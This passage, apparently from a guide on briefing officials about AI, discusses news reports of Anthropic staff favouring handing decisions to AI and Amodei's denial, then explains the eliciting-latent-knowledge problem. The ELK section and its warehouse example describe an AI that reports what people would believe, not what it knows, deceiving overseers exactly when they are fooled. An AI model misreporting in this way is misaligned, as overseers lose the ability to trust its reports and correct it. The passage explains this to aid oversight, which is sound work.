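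Two months later, on November 25, Axios reported on a view inside Anthropic that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees associated with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that humanity will and should safely hand authority over to AI. A company spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that Anthropic trains Claude to preserve it.

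Amodei called the idea that he favours surrendering human free will "absurd". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him arguing that he has defended many unpopular views in public and would have defended this one if he held it. He also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that carries out a task, such as driving a car.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reported this alongside his earlier remarks. In February he had said that people would want to turn things over to AI in some "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and in late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders who gave people orders. The February remark is compatible with his distinction between governing and carrying out tasks. The 2024 remark is harder to reconcile with it, though he was making a prediction,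 not a recommendation.

Much of the dispute is about the difference between "will" and "should", and about whose belief is in question. Amodei's denial is direct evidence of the position he is prepared to defend, but neither it nor the way Anthropic trains Claude shows what other employees think. The unnamed sources may be right about some colleagues and wrong about Amodei. The Meta and OpenAI executives who spoke up for human control that month compete with Anthropic.

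A fair note to an official would read: "Axios reports, from unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees think people should eventually hand certain decisions to AI. The chief executive denies holding this view about government. We don't know how many employees hold it." To learn more, the official could interview employees separately and in confidence, especially since whistleblower laws do little to protect opinions. The question should be specific, such as "Should an AI system ever make a decision that an elected government can't reverse?"

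### Explaining ELK in a few sentences

An official who has two minutes could hear this:

An AI system may work out things that its developers can't check. The developers can train it to give answers that people judge correct. But when people know the truth, a system that reports what it believes can give the same answers as one that reports what people would believe. The two systems' answers differ when people are fooled, which is when we most need an honest answer. Nobody has a method that reliably distinguishes the two systems, so important decisions need evidence that doesn't depend on what the system reports.

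Even this leaves room for some misreadings:

- "AI systems are always lying." The problem is that people can't always tell whether they are.
- "Then we should ignore what they say." A specific admission is worth following up, while a general reassurance is worth much less.
- "It gets its facts right, so it's honest." A system can know a great deal and still misreport what it knows.
- "Researchers have proved that this can't be solved." The existing proofs don't cover methods that look inside the model.
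- "The experts must be hiding something too." Some may be, but others are unsure, or have never been asked.

The briefer can test the explanation by asking the official about a new case, as the radon researchers did with their leaflets. For example, a company's AI monitors a warehouse and has correctly reported all 500 thefts that human guards later confirmed. The briefer asks whether the AI would also report a theft that the guards could never discover. An official who asks how anybody would find out has understood the problem, while one who answers "Yes, it has a perfect record" needs a better explanation.
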